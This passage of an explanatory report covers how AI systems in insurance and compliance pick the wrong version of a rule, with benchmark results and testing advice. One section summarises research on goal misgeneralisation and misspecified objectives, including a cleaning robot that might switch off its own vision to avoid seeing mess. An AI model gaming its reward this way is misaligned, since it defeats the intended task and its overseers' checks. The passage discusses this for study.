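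The models were right on single rules 87.13% to 95.48% of the time, but the best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, got every rule right in only 36.90% of claims, and the worst did so in 14.68%. The number of rules per claim accounts for most of the best model's drop. Each claim has about 23 rules, and a model that is right 95.48% of the time on each, with independent errors, would get all 23 right in about 35% of claims.

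The other models' errors were less evenly spread. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 87.13% of single rules right. By the same multiplication, it would get every rule right in only 4% of claims, but it did so in 26.51%. Its errors must therefore cluster, and it got one property rule wrong in 76.56% of the claims where that rule applied. A firm can work on repairing a specific cluster like that. Human errors clustered even more. Four claims experts who checked about a tenth of the claim families matched 93.99% of the single-rule answers, slightly fewer than the best model, but got every rule right in 92.46% of claims.

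The models also decided whether each claim was payable, and were right 74.23% to 80.19% of the time. In 48.20% to 67.49% of all claims, depending on the model, the decision was right even though the model had misjudged at least one rule. About 60% of GPT-5.6-Sol's right decisions came with a rule error. In another 2% to 5% of claims, a model judged every rule correctly but still got the decision wrong.

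The researchers asked for the payout decision in a separate request that did not include the rule texts. A wrong judgement on a rule may therefore have played no part in the decision, and a wrong decision doesn't prove that the model would have failed if given the rules. The mixed results do show that a right decision is weak evidence of sound judgement on the rules.

The researchers also changed selected facts while keeping the rules fixed, so that at least one judgement had to change. They grouped the rules into three broader questions: whether the claimant was eligible, what caused the loss, and whether the policy covered it. When the new facts reversed the answer to one of these questions, the models missed the change in 29% to 40% of the cases they had originally judged correctly. A model can therefore fail to adapt to a new case even when no rule has changed.

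Real claims may be harder than the synthetic ones, which a language model wrote. The researchers note that real files may have missing or conflicting evidence. Using a different model to write the synthetic files changed payout accuracy by at most 1.09 points, so the results do not seem to depend on which model wrote them.

### Recognising which rule was valid when

Models may be fairly good at applying a single rule, but they are much worse at working out which version applies. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, March 2026) tested this on Korean law with 100 multiple-choice questions. Each question summarized a real judgment and described a change in the law, such as a ruling that a statute was unconstitutional. The four options were different combinations of when the offence and the trial took place, before or after the change. The model had to pick the combination under which a court could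 reach a similar conclusion. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model and reasoning setting | Score when the older rule governs | Score when the newer rule governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, low | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5, medium | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5, high | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 62.0% |

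Missing knowledge alone can't explain a score well below 25%, since random guessing would score higher. With little reasoning, GPT-5 and Llama seem to have consistently favored the newer rule. Medium reasoning removed much of that bias from GPT-5, but high reasoning brought almost no further improvement.

On another task in the benchmark, more reasoning lowered accuracy when the model received only part of the necessary law. The model was given some statutes and a question from a legal advice service, and had to say whether it needed another statute and, if so, which. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 71.7% with minimal reasoning to 65.1% with low reasoning. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, scored 75.7% in its ordinary version and 65.4% in its reasoning version. Jung and colleagues suspect that the models filled the gap with remembered law instead of detecting that a statute was missing. Anyone who runs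 the correct-rule test should therefore supply the whole governing rule, including its definitions and exceptions, because a fragment could cause a new error that the auditor would mistake for a capability failure.

### When no clause applies

Sometimes the right answer is that the document has no rule for the case. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne, April 2026) tested for this with ten simplified life-insurance contracts and 58 scenarios. For each of the 580 pairs, a model had to say whether the contract covered the scenario, denied it or did not apply to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 87.76% of pairs, ChatGPT-5.3 in 72.93% and Gemini-3 in 65.17%.

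The three models made 430 errors in total, most of them on contracts where the right label was "not applicable". In 207 of the errors, a model answered "denied" instead, and in 126 it answered "covered". In one scenario, a customer wants to borrow against the policy after a year. One of the contracts has no clause about loans, and all three models treated the missing clause as a refusal.

This is partly a matter of convention. A customer who wants a loan can't get one whether the contract rules out loans or never mentions them, and Mridul and colleagues count both outcomes as a "gap" in the customer's protection. They suggest that the models were often using a different decision logic rather than simply overlooking the text. The 126 errors in the other direction are harder to excuse. In a scenario about a policy on two lives, only one of the ten contracts was of that type, but ChatGPT marked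 nearly all of them as covering the scenario, apparently because they all paid a death benefit.

For an insurer, "not applicable" often means that a different document governs, so a claims system that can only pay or refuse can't report that it is using the wrong contract. All three models gave the same wrong answer in 33 of the 580 pairs, so agreement between models can't replace an independent human check of which rule governs.

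### Goal misgeneralisation and misspecified objectives

AI safety researchers draw a related distinction for systems that learn. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a program to dodge obstacles and reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a program keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. If the program had got stuck or died, that would have been a capability failure.

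"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" makes the difference precise by comparing two explanations for a program's sequence of actions, τ. One treats the program as an agent optimising some reward, and the other treats it as a device that optimises nothing. If the agent explanation makes the observed actions more probable, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), and the program still earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralised its goal. In the paper's CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

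*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any system that learns. Under its definition, the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit a different task instead. The system need not have anything like a desire. In one example, a language model saw ten sums that each had two unknown values, and learned to ask the user for these before answering. When it was then given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. The number of unknowns had never varied in the examples, just as the policy wording never varied in the leak insurer's training data.

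A context mismatch can be a case of goal misgeneralisation, but often isn't. Suppose the bank's model can see that a client is high-risk, has both thresholds in its input and picks the right one when reminded, but otherwise uses 25% because nearly all its past clients were ordinary companies. That failure fits both definitions. A scoring model that never receives the client's class doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' condition, because it can't do the intended task. A rules engine with an outdated threshold doesn't meet it either, because it hasn't learned anything. A language model that faithfully applies the wrong passage from a document store may be doing what its developers intended.

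*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a misspecified objective as a formal objective whose pursuit leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". One example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so might switch off its own vision. The paper distinguishes this fault from a correct objective that fails because the training data was insufficient or poorly chosen, and it places distribution shift in that second category. Goal misgeneralisation also belongs there, because the feedback in training was correct but compatible with more than one goal. A system can have both faults at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

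The correct-rule test can make a misspecified objective look like a lack of ability. If the bank trained its model to minimize requests for documents, the model might leave out small shareholders even when given the 10% rule. The error would remain in the rerun, although the model may be able to list the right people. The auditor can check by asking the model directly who holds more than 10%. If it answers correctly, the fault probably lies in what the bank trained it to do.

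Langosco and colleagues concede that capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, as most scoring models do. The two are easier to tell apart in insurance and compliance because the old rule usually exists in writing, so an auditor can work out what it implies for each case and compare that with what the model did.

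### Whether choosing the rule is itself a capability

The distinction between a capability failure and a context mismatch looks artificial for general-purpose models, because every mismatch can be seen as a capability failure. If a bank gives such a model the client's whole file and the entire compliance manual and asks whom to identify, finding the right threshold is part of the task. A model that picks the wrong one has failed at something a competent compliance officer can do.

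Researchers measure rule selection as a skill. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 62.47 out of 100 in Yuan and colleagues' test of identifying the necessary rules, and 60.43 when it received the rules and had to apply them. The boundary between the two skills is unclear, because rules include conditions on when they apply. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models enforce written policies on conversations, found that models often matched a keyword without checking whether the rule covered the situation. In a case from *RGDT-Bench*, a contract protected commercial secrets outright, but other information only if someone had designated it confidential. The model applied the designation requirement to both. Auditors might disagree about whether it chose the wrong rule or misread the right one.

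*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on samples from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments. The judgments date from the years after the country's Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes in 2021, but the older statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events. The models had to name the applicable provisions from the correct version of the law. All nine scored above 0.70 out of 1 when the new code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. In most of their errors, they applied the new code to cases governed by the old law.

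The models had the relevant legal knowledge. Given the text of a provision, they could identify which of two statutes it came from 88% to 100% of the time, and all of them correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about when each version applies. A higher reasoning setting did not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.13 and 0.15 on old-law cases at every setting. Its score rose to between 0.47 and 0.50 when the researchers added a short reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the new law was retroactive, without indicating which law to choose. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less from the reminder, going from 0.014 to 0.113 at its highest setting.

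This may explain why extra reasoning helped GPT-5 in *CALRK-Bench*. Those questions describe the change in the law and ask about timing, so they already contain the reminder. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. By that standard, Gemini has a substantial latent ability to choose the right version. Its scores were still far from perfect with the reminder, though, so the lack of a reminder was not the only problem.

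The objection is therefore partly right, because choosing a rule is a capability that models can lack. But whether a particular error is a capability failure depends on the component's task. If a filter passes the model only the rule for ordinary companies, and the model is instructed to apply that rule and does so correctly, then the model has performed its task correctly. The fault is in the filter, and making the model better at applying rules would not have prevented the error.

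If the bank asks the model to choose the threshold, a rule governs that choice too, such as "use the threshold for the client's class on the date of the application". The auditor can run the correct-rule test on that step by giving the model this instruction, the client's class and the date. If the model then picks the right threshold, it had been missing an instruction or a fact, but if it still picks the wrong one, it has a capability failure in rule selection. The auditor has to make this distinction separately for each step, so if the model does the whole job at once, the auditor first has to break the job into steps.

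Telling these failures apart is useful because their remedies differ. A faulty filter needs correcting, and a missing instruction may take one sentence to add. If the model can't choose the rule reliably, the bank can use a few lines of code to choose it from the client's class and the date. The bank only needs a more capable model, better training or a person to do the work if the model can't apply the rule.

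Buying a more capable model can make some problems worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using a model of the world and an estimate of the reward. If the reward estimate is biased, improving the model of the world makes the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. Similarly, the better the leak insurer's model followed the old limit, the more claims for 15-to-30-day leaks it wrongly refused.

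Huang and colleagues also compared the models' scores on old-law cases with their scores on three well-known tests of scientific, academic and coding ability. Without a reminder to check which law applied, the correlations were weak, between 0.15 and 0.19. With the short reminder, they rose to between 0.47 and 0.70, so general ability was a much better predictor of how well the models handled old-law cases.

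## Setting the scope and testing the choice of rule before release

A firm can use the correct-rule test to explain an error after a system has made it. Before release there are no errors to rerun, so the firm has to decide which cases the system may handle and then check that the system picks the governing rule for each kind of case.

### The scope record

A scope record is a written statement of the products, places, dates, people and rule versions for which a firm has approved a system. The leak insurer, whose new wording raised the limit on leaks from 14 days to 30 on 1 January, might write this one for its claims model:

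| Entry | Approved scope |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the leak exclusion applies |
| Product | Ordinary household policies, not holiday homes |
| Place | England and Wales |
| People | Owners who live in the home, not landlords |
| Dates | Policies that started or last renewed between 1 January last year and 31 December this year |
| Rule versions | 14-day wording for policies that started or renewed before 1 January this year, 30-day wording from that date |
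| Facts required | Product code, postcode, occupancy, start or renewal date, length of the leak |
| Any other case | A claims handler decides |

The dates entry must name the event it refers to. "Claims from 2026" could mean policies that started in 2026, leaks that began then or forms that arrived then, and a claim can belong to one of these groups but not another. The required facts are listed because the software needs them to tell whether a case is in scope. A claim with no start date on file counts as out of scope.

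Nobody in the firm is likely to know enough to sign the record alone. The manager responsible for household policies knows that a new wording begins on 1 January. The developers know which fields the model receives and whether its training data included any claims under that wording. The manager and the developers should sign, along with someone from compliance or model validation who did not build the system and has the power to stop the release. If the insurer buys the model, it needs the developers' information from the supplier in writing, but its own staff still sign. The Federal Reserve asks banks in its guidance to analyse any use of a model beyond its original application, which is hard to do without a written record of that application.

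Once the system is in use, a short piece of code checks each case against the recorded scope before it reaches the model. An assistant that answers customers' questions can decline an out-of-scope question and give a phone number. An out-of-scope claim still needs a decision, so it goes to a claims handler, preferably without a provisional answer that the handler might simply approve. Either way, the software needs a "not decided" outcome, separate from refusing the claim.

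Leaving this check to the model is risky. A scoring model can't decline, because its formula turns any complete set of inputs into a number. A language model can decline, but may not do so when it should. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) asked two models 115 questions about German law that had changed after the models were trained. They instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to give a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient. In one condition they provided no texts, so a model that took the instructions literally would have refused every time. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, and got the outcome right on 40% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times, and got the outcome right on only 28 of the other 93 questions.

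A narrow scope takes more staff time. If 4% of the leak insurer's 1,000 monthly claims fall outside the record, handlers have 40 more files a month to decide. The insurer can reduce that number by widening the scope, but only after testing the system on the added cases.

### Testing on later data

Developers usually hold back some past cases from training and test the model on them. If they choose these cases at random, the test set comes from the same months as the training set, in the same proportions, so the test measures how well the model would have done in the past. In a time-ordered test, they train on earlier cases and test on later ones, which is closer to what happens after release.

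Suppose the leak insurer retrains its model at the end of June on 18 months of correctly decided claims, twelve from before the new wording and six from after it. The model still doesn't receive the start date. On average, a quarter of the claims from the last six months fall under the 30-day wording, which is one in twelve of all the claims. The model therefore learns the 14-day limit however the developers split the data. If it makes no other mistakes, the measured error depends only on which claims they test it on:

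| Claims in the test | Share on the 30-day wording | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from all 18 months | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| January to June | 25.0% | 3.0% |
| June only | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| July, the first month in use | 54.2% | 6.5% |

Even the June test slightly underestimates the error rate after release, because policies keep renewing. But an error rate that rises as the test claims get more recent is a warning, and a random sample would have hidden that rise.

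Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, measured the difference on a real compliance task, the detection of illicit Bitcoin payments. They used 46,564 labelled transactions from a public dataset that covers 49 consecutive periods. Their main model was a simple scoring model with 165 inputs, which flagged a transaction if its estimated probability of being illicit reached a threshold, τ. They chose the τ that gave the smallest loss on the training data:

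L(τ) = C_FN × FN(τ) + C_FP × FP(τ)

FN is the number of illicit transactions the model misses, FP is the number of lawful ones it flags, and each C is the cost of one error of that type. Bhatt and Sharma assumed that a miss costs either 10 or 25 times as much as a false alarm.

| Measure | Random split | Trained on periods 1–34, tested on 35–49 |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.966 | 0.892 |
| PR-AUC | 0.769 | 0.362 |
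| Illicit share of the top 1% of scores | 82.1% | 43.1% |
| Loss if a miss costs 10 times as much | 2,682 | 5,359 |
| Loss if a miss costs 25 times as much | 4,082 | 7,579 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen illicit transaction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lawful one. It stayed high, so a team that watched only this measure might have released the model without concern. PR-AUC summarises what share of flagged transactions are illicit as the threshold varies. It fell partly because illicit transactions became rarer (from 14.3% in the early periods to 5.3% in the later ones), which lowers PR-AUC even if the model ranks transactions as well as before. The loss nearly doubled, even though rarer crime should mean fewer costly misses. The two test sets differ in size, however, so the loss totals are only roughly comparable.

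XGBoost, a more powerful model, reached a PR-AUC of 0.978 on the random split but did little better than the simple model on the later periods, with a loss of 7,521 compared with 7,579. A firm that compared the two on a random split would have chosen XGBoost and gained almost nothing.

Bhatt and Sharma also simulated regular retraining. For each period, they trained the model on the previous ten, set the threshold on the same data and applied both to the new period. They compared the resulting loss with the loss from the best threshold chosen with hindsight. The average loss was 51% higher than this benchmark when a miss was weighted 10 times as heavily as a false alarm, and 75% higher when it was weighted 25 times as heavily. Averaging the ratios for each period instead puts the loss at about double the benchmark, because periods with small losses then count as much as periods with large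 ones. Resetting the threshold on the most recent two to seven periods did not close the gap.

The study covers one dataset, in which the rule stayed the same but the share of illicit transactions and the way the model scored them changed. It is good evidence for testing in time order, but doesn't show how often such a test would catch a context mismatch. The pattern extends to legal decisions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained language models on Ukrainian court decisions from one of three periods, divided by the outbreak of war in 2014 and the full-scale invasion in 2022, and found severe performance losses on later periods.

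A time-ordered test can reveal only changes that have already reached the data. If the leak insurer tests its model in December, every claim on file falls under the 14-day wording. The model passes whichever months the developers hold back, even though it will be wrong on 12% of claims a year after the wording changes. But the new wording has already been written by December, so the insurer can write its own test cases for it.

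### Matched cases

Matched cases are two or more test cases that are identical except for one fact, such as the date, place or product that decides the governing rule. Somebody who knows the rules writes down the right answer to each. The leak insurer could start with these five pairs:

| Facts in common | What differs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Household policy, 20-day leak | Policy renewed on 31 December or 1 January | Refuse / pay |
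| Household policy, 10-day leak | Policy renewed on 31 December or 1 January | Pay / pay |
| Household policy, 40-day leak | Policy renewed on 31 December or 1 January | Refuse / refuse |
| Household policy renewed in October, 20-day leak | Owner found the leak in November or February | Refuse / refuse |
| Policy renewed on 1 January, 10-day leak | Household or holiday-home policy | Pay / refuse |

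The answer should change in only two of the five pairs. The other three test whether the system wrongly reacts to a difference that has no legal effect. The October policy, for example, would expose a system that picks the wording by the date of the leak. A system that applies the 14-day limit to everything would pass those three pairs, so the insurer should report results for the two groups separately.

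It should also count a pair as passed only if both answers are right. In the first pair, a system that always uses the newest wording gets one answer right even though it ignores the renewal date.

The renewal dates should fall immediately on either side of the cutoff. If somebody has typed 1 February instead of 1 January into the filter, policies renewed on 31 December and 1 January will both get the 14-day limit, and the pair will fail. A December policy paired with a March one would pass despite the error.

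A rules engine gives the same answer every time, so one pair on each boundary may be enough. A language model needs many pairs, with the facts described in different ways. If it passes 60 out of 60, its true failure rate could still be about 5%, since a system that fails one pair in twenty has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 (0.95⁶⁰). Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 pairs with no failures. Both figures assume that the pairs are independent and resemble the cases the system will handle.

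*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to test five models that predict court judgments on 31 types of revision to a statute. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark draws on the history of China's criminal code. Because a newly revised law has few or no judgments to compare a prediction with, Han and colleagues specified how the prediction should respond to each revision, an approach that software engineers call metamorphic testing. For example, if a revision widens the group of people an offence covers, the prediction for someone in the added group should change from not guilty to guilty, while predictions for everyone already covered should stay the same.

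The models were reliable when the prediction should stay the same and struggled when it should change, as they would if they ignored the revision altogether. The language models adapted better than the other models to changes in the length of a sentence, but not to other types of revision. Han and colleagues also found that every model did better when a change was explicit than when the researchers had rephrased it, and they suspect that the models match keywords. Some of an insurer's test cases should therefore use different wording from the policy. For example, a case could say that a couple "took out the cover on New Year's Day" instead of giving a start date in the usual form.

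Other benchmarks use variations of this idea. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) pairs changes to a case that should alter a model's prediction with changes that should not. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) presents the facts of an environmental offence twice, once with the original provision and once with an altered version, and has an expected answer for each. The model receives the relevant provision both times, so this tests whether it follows the text it is given. To test rule selection, the insurer has to change the date and leave the system to find the provision that applies.

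### German questions with a date in the facts

Prior and colleagues tested rule selection with questions about six German statutes, including the civil, tax and commercial codes. A language model wrote questions whose answers had changed when the law changed, and included a date in the facts of each one. Legal experts checked 697 of these questions and accepted 312. Of those accepted, 115 depended on an amendment made after 1 November 2024, too recent to be in the training data of the models tested on them. Another 113 depended on an older version of a single provision. The remaining 84 required several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

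In one question, an auditor negligently approves a company's faulty accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The law at the time limited the auditor's liability to €1 million, but the limit has since risen to €1.5 million. The company can therefore recover only €1 million, but a model that applies the current limit will answer €1.2 million.

The researchers compared answers from memory, answers with web search, and answers based on passages from a store of dated statutes. In the last condition, software first removed every version that was not in force on the date in the question. The table shows how often the outcome was fully correct:

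| Model | Law the question needs | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Amended after training | 24.35% | 63.48% | 86.96% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Amended after training | 40.00% | 46.96% | 83.48% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version, one provision | 49.56% | 46.90% | 72.57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version, one provision | 35.40% | 63.72% | 78.76% |
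| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version, one provision | 37.17% | 39.82% | 50.44% |

Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores no longer reflect what language models can do. The comparison between conditions is more likely to hold, because no model can learn an amendment made after its training.

Many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as lawful or unlawful, so random guessing would often be right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 24.35%, partly because it refused some questions, but it was right on only 30% of the 93 it answered. A model that applies the old rule will do worse than chance on questions chosen because the rule has changed. The researchers also graded the legal reasoning. On the questions about recent amendments, neither model's reasoning was ever fully correct from memory, and with retrieval it was fully correct about half the time, so some of the right outcomes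 still rested on faulty reasoning.

Accuracy rose from 24.35% to 86.96% when the model was given legal text filtered by date, having had none before, so the filter alone does not explain the rise. Prior and colleagues tested some of the questions without the filter and report a substantial drop in accuracy, but give no figure.

On the questions about older law, the models also made the opposite error and applied rules that were too new. Working from memory, they used the right version throughout in only 12% to 35% of the answers about a single provision. Web search did not reliably fix this. Scores with search were 0.20 to 0.24 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for events before late October 2014 than for later ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of a statute.

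Prior and colleagues found no significant gap between older and more recent events in the other conditions, and describe their evidence for a bias towards newer law as mixed. However, every question in that comparison required a superseded version of the law. A model that always applied current law would do badly on both groups, so a small gap between them is little evidence either way. Huang and colleagues measured the bias more directly in Chinese judgments. When a model missed a law it needed, 69% to 94% of the errors, depending on the model, came from using the new Civil Code in place of an earlier statute. GPT-5 showed the same preference in *CALRK-Bench*.

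### Thai court decisions and the wrong version of the right section

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how often court decisions cite law that has since changed. It compared the statutes cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the text in force on 1 September 2026. At least one cited section had changed or disappeared in 50.7% of all the decisions and in 67.1% of those from the Supreme Court. Half of the decisions from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years, so the problem is not limited to old cases.

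In one case, a woman died with no husband, children, living parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court ruled against the sister in 2014 because the law did not include siblings among the relatives who could receive the money. An amendment added them in 2015. A language model's answer matched the court's decision when the prompt contained the text in force in 2014, but granted the sister's claim when the prompt contained the current text of the same section.

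The researchers repeated this comparison on 1,670 cases with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They gave each model the sections the court had relied on, either as they stood on the date of the decision or as they stand today. A panel of three language models then graded the answers on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use.

| Cases | Number | Points lost with the current text |
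|---|---|---|
| Cited law unchanged | 487 | 0.01 |
| Cited law amended | 759 | 0.25 |
| of which the rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| of which only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| Cited law repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The loss of 0.79 points on repealed sections mostly measures the effect of missing law, because those sections have no current text. The loss on amended sections, which measures the effect of misleading law, looks small partly because it averages over many weak models, some of which scored below 3 points even with the right text. Models that make better use of the text they receive can lose more when it is wrong, and the strongest models lost up to 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law.

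Many legal benchmarks check whether a model cites the right sections. This can't detect the error in the sister's case, because the section has the same number before and after the amendment. The model gets full marks for its citation both times, even though it reaches opposite conclusions. In cases where the rule had changed, using the current text lowered the citation score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the examiners' score by 0.45 out of 10. Those drops are almost the same as a share of each scale, so the averages are a weaker reason to distrust citation scores than the fact that they never check the version. An insurer that audits its system by checking that each letter cites the right clause will miss the same error unless it also checks the edition of the policy.

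In these tests, larger edits did more damage on average, but edits that changed only the wording did none at any size. An amendment to Thailand's Bankruptcy Act removed a protection for buyers who had acted in good faith just by replacing a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to section 115 alone. Somebody who understands the rule therefore has to read each amendment and decide whether it could change an answer, in which case it needs new test cases.

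Ready-made tests are unlikely to show whether a system chooses the right rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that only nine record which version of a statute an answer relies on, and none grades a model on whether it used the right version.

The researchers did not compare old and current text on the best commercial models, so nobody knows how much those models' scores would fall. They did test those models on 500 cases with a search tool limited to the law in force on the date of the decision. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 7.78 out of 10, compared with 7.40 from memory alone. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7.28, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39.

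### Filtering by date before the search

When a language model with retrieval mixes up versions of a policy, the error usually occurs in the search. The search software turns the question and each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Two editions of a policy that differ only in one number, "14" in one and "30" in the other, have almost the same embedding. Adding "policy renewed in October" to the question barely helps, because neither passage mentions October.

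The wrong version of a document can match a query better than the right one. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a software library. A user asks for the default value of a setting in version 2.0. The setting was only added in version 2.1, so all the later manuals describe it and the manual for 2.0 does not. An ordinary search ranked the correct manual last of seven. *VersionRAG* concludes that a system must use the version as a hard filter, removing all other versions before the search begins.

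For the leak insurer, this takes four steps:

1. Staff store each edition of each wording with its product, its place and the dates on which it begins and ends.
2. When a claim arrives, code reads the date that selects the wording, here the start or latest renewal of the policy, from the policy record.
3. The code discards every passage from another product or place, and every edition that was not in force on that date.
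4. The search looks for the best match among the passages that remain, and the system records which edition it passed to the model.

If d is the selecting date, the third step keeps an edition only if

begin ≤ d < end

The second sign has to be "less than" because the 14-day wording ends on 1 January, the day the 30-day wording begins. With "less than or equal to" in both places, a policy that renewed on 1 January would match both editions.

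Stuhlmann and colleagues tested their own version-aware system on 547 questions about amended British Acts of Parliament. With four language models, ordinary retrieval answered 21% to 26% of the questions correctly, while the version-aware system answered 68% to 75%. The system links versions in a graph and stores a description of each change between them, but most of the benefit requires neither. On a separate set of questions about software manuals, a plain filter on document and version got 85.5% right with one of the models. The graph without the descriptions got 86.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the full system got 94.4%. The descriptions helped with questions about when something had changed, which a claims system rarely has to answer. Adding a place or a product to the filter is also simple, because each is just one more condition.

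The search method seems to matter less after the date filter has been applied. Prior and colleagues compared using embeddings to find the closest passages with having the language model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents, both after the date filter. They found no significant difference between the two methods on questions about recent amendments.

The same approach works without a language model. A rules engine can look up the limit in a table with start and end dates, and a scoring model can receive the limit in force as an input. The matched cases for each boundary then test the filter and the model together.

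### Which date selects the rule

A date filter works only if it receives the right date, and an insurance claim has several dates. Suppose a policy at the leak insurer renewed on 20 November. A leak began on 28 December, and the owner found it 20 days later, on 17 January. The owner filed a claim on 19 January, and the insurer decided it on 10 February.

| Date given to the filter | Limit returned | Decision |
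|---|---|---|
| Policy renewed, 20 November | 14 days | Refuse (correct) |
| Leak began, 28 December | 14 days | Refuse (correct by luck) |
| Leak found, 17 January | 30 days | Pay (wrong) |
| Claim filed, 19 January | 30 days | Pay (wrong) |
| Claim decided, 10 February | 30 days | Pay (wrong) |

There is no general rule for choosing the right date, but the contract or statute that makes the change usually has a transitional clause specifying which cases the new version applies to.

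One case can also need several dates. In a claim with an injury, the policy's start date might determine which wording applies, and the accident date might determine the compensation tariff. The deadline for replying to the customer would normally run from the filing date, and a sanctions check needs the list in force on the day of payment. Using a single "as of" date for the whole case would give wrong results for some of these. It is safer to store with each rule, next to its begin and end dates, the name of the date that selects it. A lawyer or product manager can fill this in from the transitional clause when the rule enters the store, and the scope record can repeat it.

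In their research benchmarks, Prior and colleagues filter by the date of the facts, while Akarajaradwong and colleagues use the date of the court's decision. The decision date gives the right text in the sister's case, because the amendment came a year after the ruling, but in general it is only an approximation. Huang and colleagues explain that courts normally apply the law in force when the relevant events took place, and a judgment may come years later. The Thai benchmark's group of repealed laws includes some that were no longer in force when the court applied them.

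### What a date filter cannot fix

Some cases have no single date that determines which rule applies. For example, a leak might begin on 20 December and continue after the policy renews on 1 January with different limits. The filter will return one of the two contracts, depending on which date it receives, but the insurer has to work out from their terms which one covers the loss, or whether each covers part of it. The scope record can specify that every leak spanning a renewal goes to a claims handler.

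Finding the decisive event can take legal judgement. Huang and colleagues describe a dispute about a guarantee given in 2016. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021, and the court ruled in 2023. The file contains all three dates and probably many more, and a program can't pick the right one by its position in the text. In the German study, software found the date by matching a pattern, which is easier in a short question written around one date than in a bundle of letters and invoices. An insurer avoids part of this problem by reading the start date from its policy records.

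Exceptions are harder to handle because a strict filter can remove the text that governs them. Chinese law, for example, allows some provisions of the new code to govern earlier events when they fill a gap in the old law or better protect the parties' rights. The system could retrieve both versions and let the model choose, but models are not yet dependable at this. Huang and colleagues tried giving models a short account of when newer law applies to earlier events, including the exceptions. On cases governed by the old law, the score of one model, Qwen3-80B in its reasoning version, rose from 0.028 to 0.512 out of 1, a large gain that still leaves it at about half the maximum. Until models do better, it makes sense for code to handle the ordinary transitions and for a person to handle the exceptions.

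The filter also can't make a model search or read well. In the Thai tests, switching the search tool from current law to the law in force on the relevant date raised the share of the court's sections it found only from 40% to 48%. Several small models never used the tool, so the switch made no difference to them. Even when given the right sections directly, the five best models scored only 7.58 to 8.04 out of 10. Models can also have trouble combining rules. With date-filtered retrieval, ChatGPT-5.2 got 72.57% of outcomes right on the German questions that needed one older provision, but 57.14% on those that needed several.

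The filter relies on the dates and documents in the store, so staff have to keep both current after release. Court rulings such as *Hicks* need their own entries, selected by a date other than the date of the loss. A filter that used the date of the loss would have hidden that 2018 ruling from every open claim for an earlier leak.

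## Monitoring cases, rules and coverage in use

Months may pass before an audit or an appeal reveals that a system's decision was wrong. In the meantime, the firm can monitor three things without knowing the correct decisions: the mix of incoming cases, the rules that govern them, and whether each system checks everything it should.

### Comparing incoming cases with a baseline

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a mix of cases has moved. Staff divide the cases into categories and work out each category's share in a baseline period, q, and in the current period, p. They then add up one term for each category:

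PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

If the two mixes are identical, the index is 0. Any difference raises it, because p − q and ln(p/q) always have the same sign.

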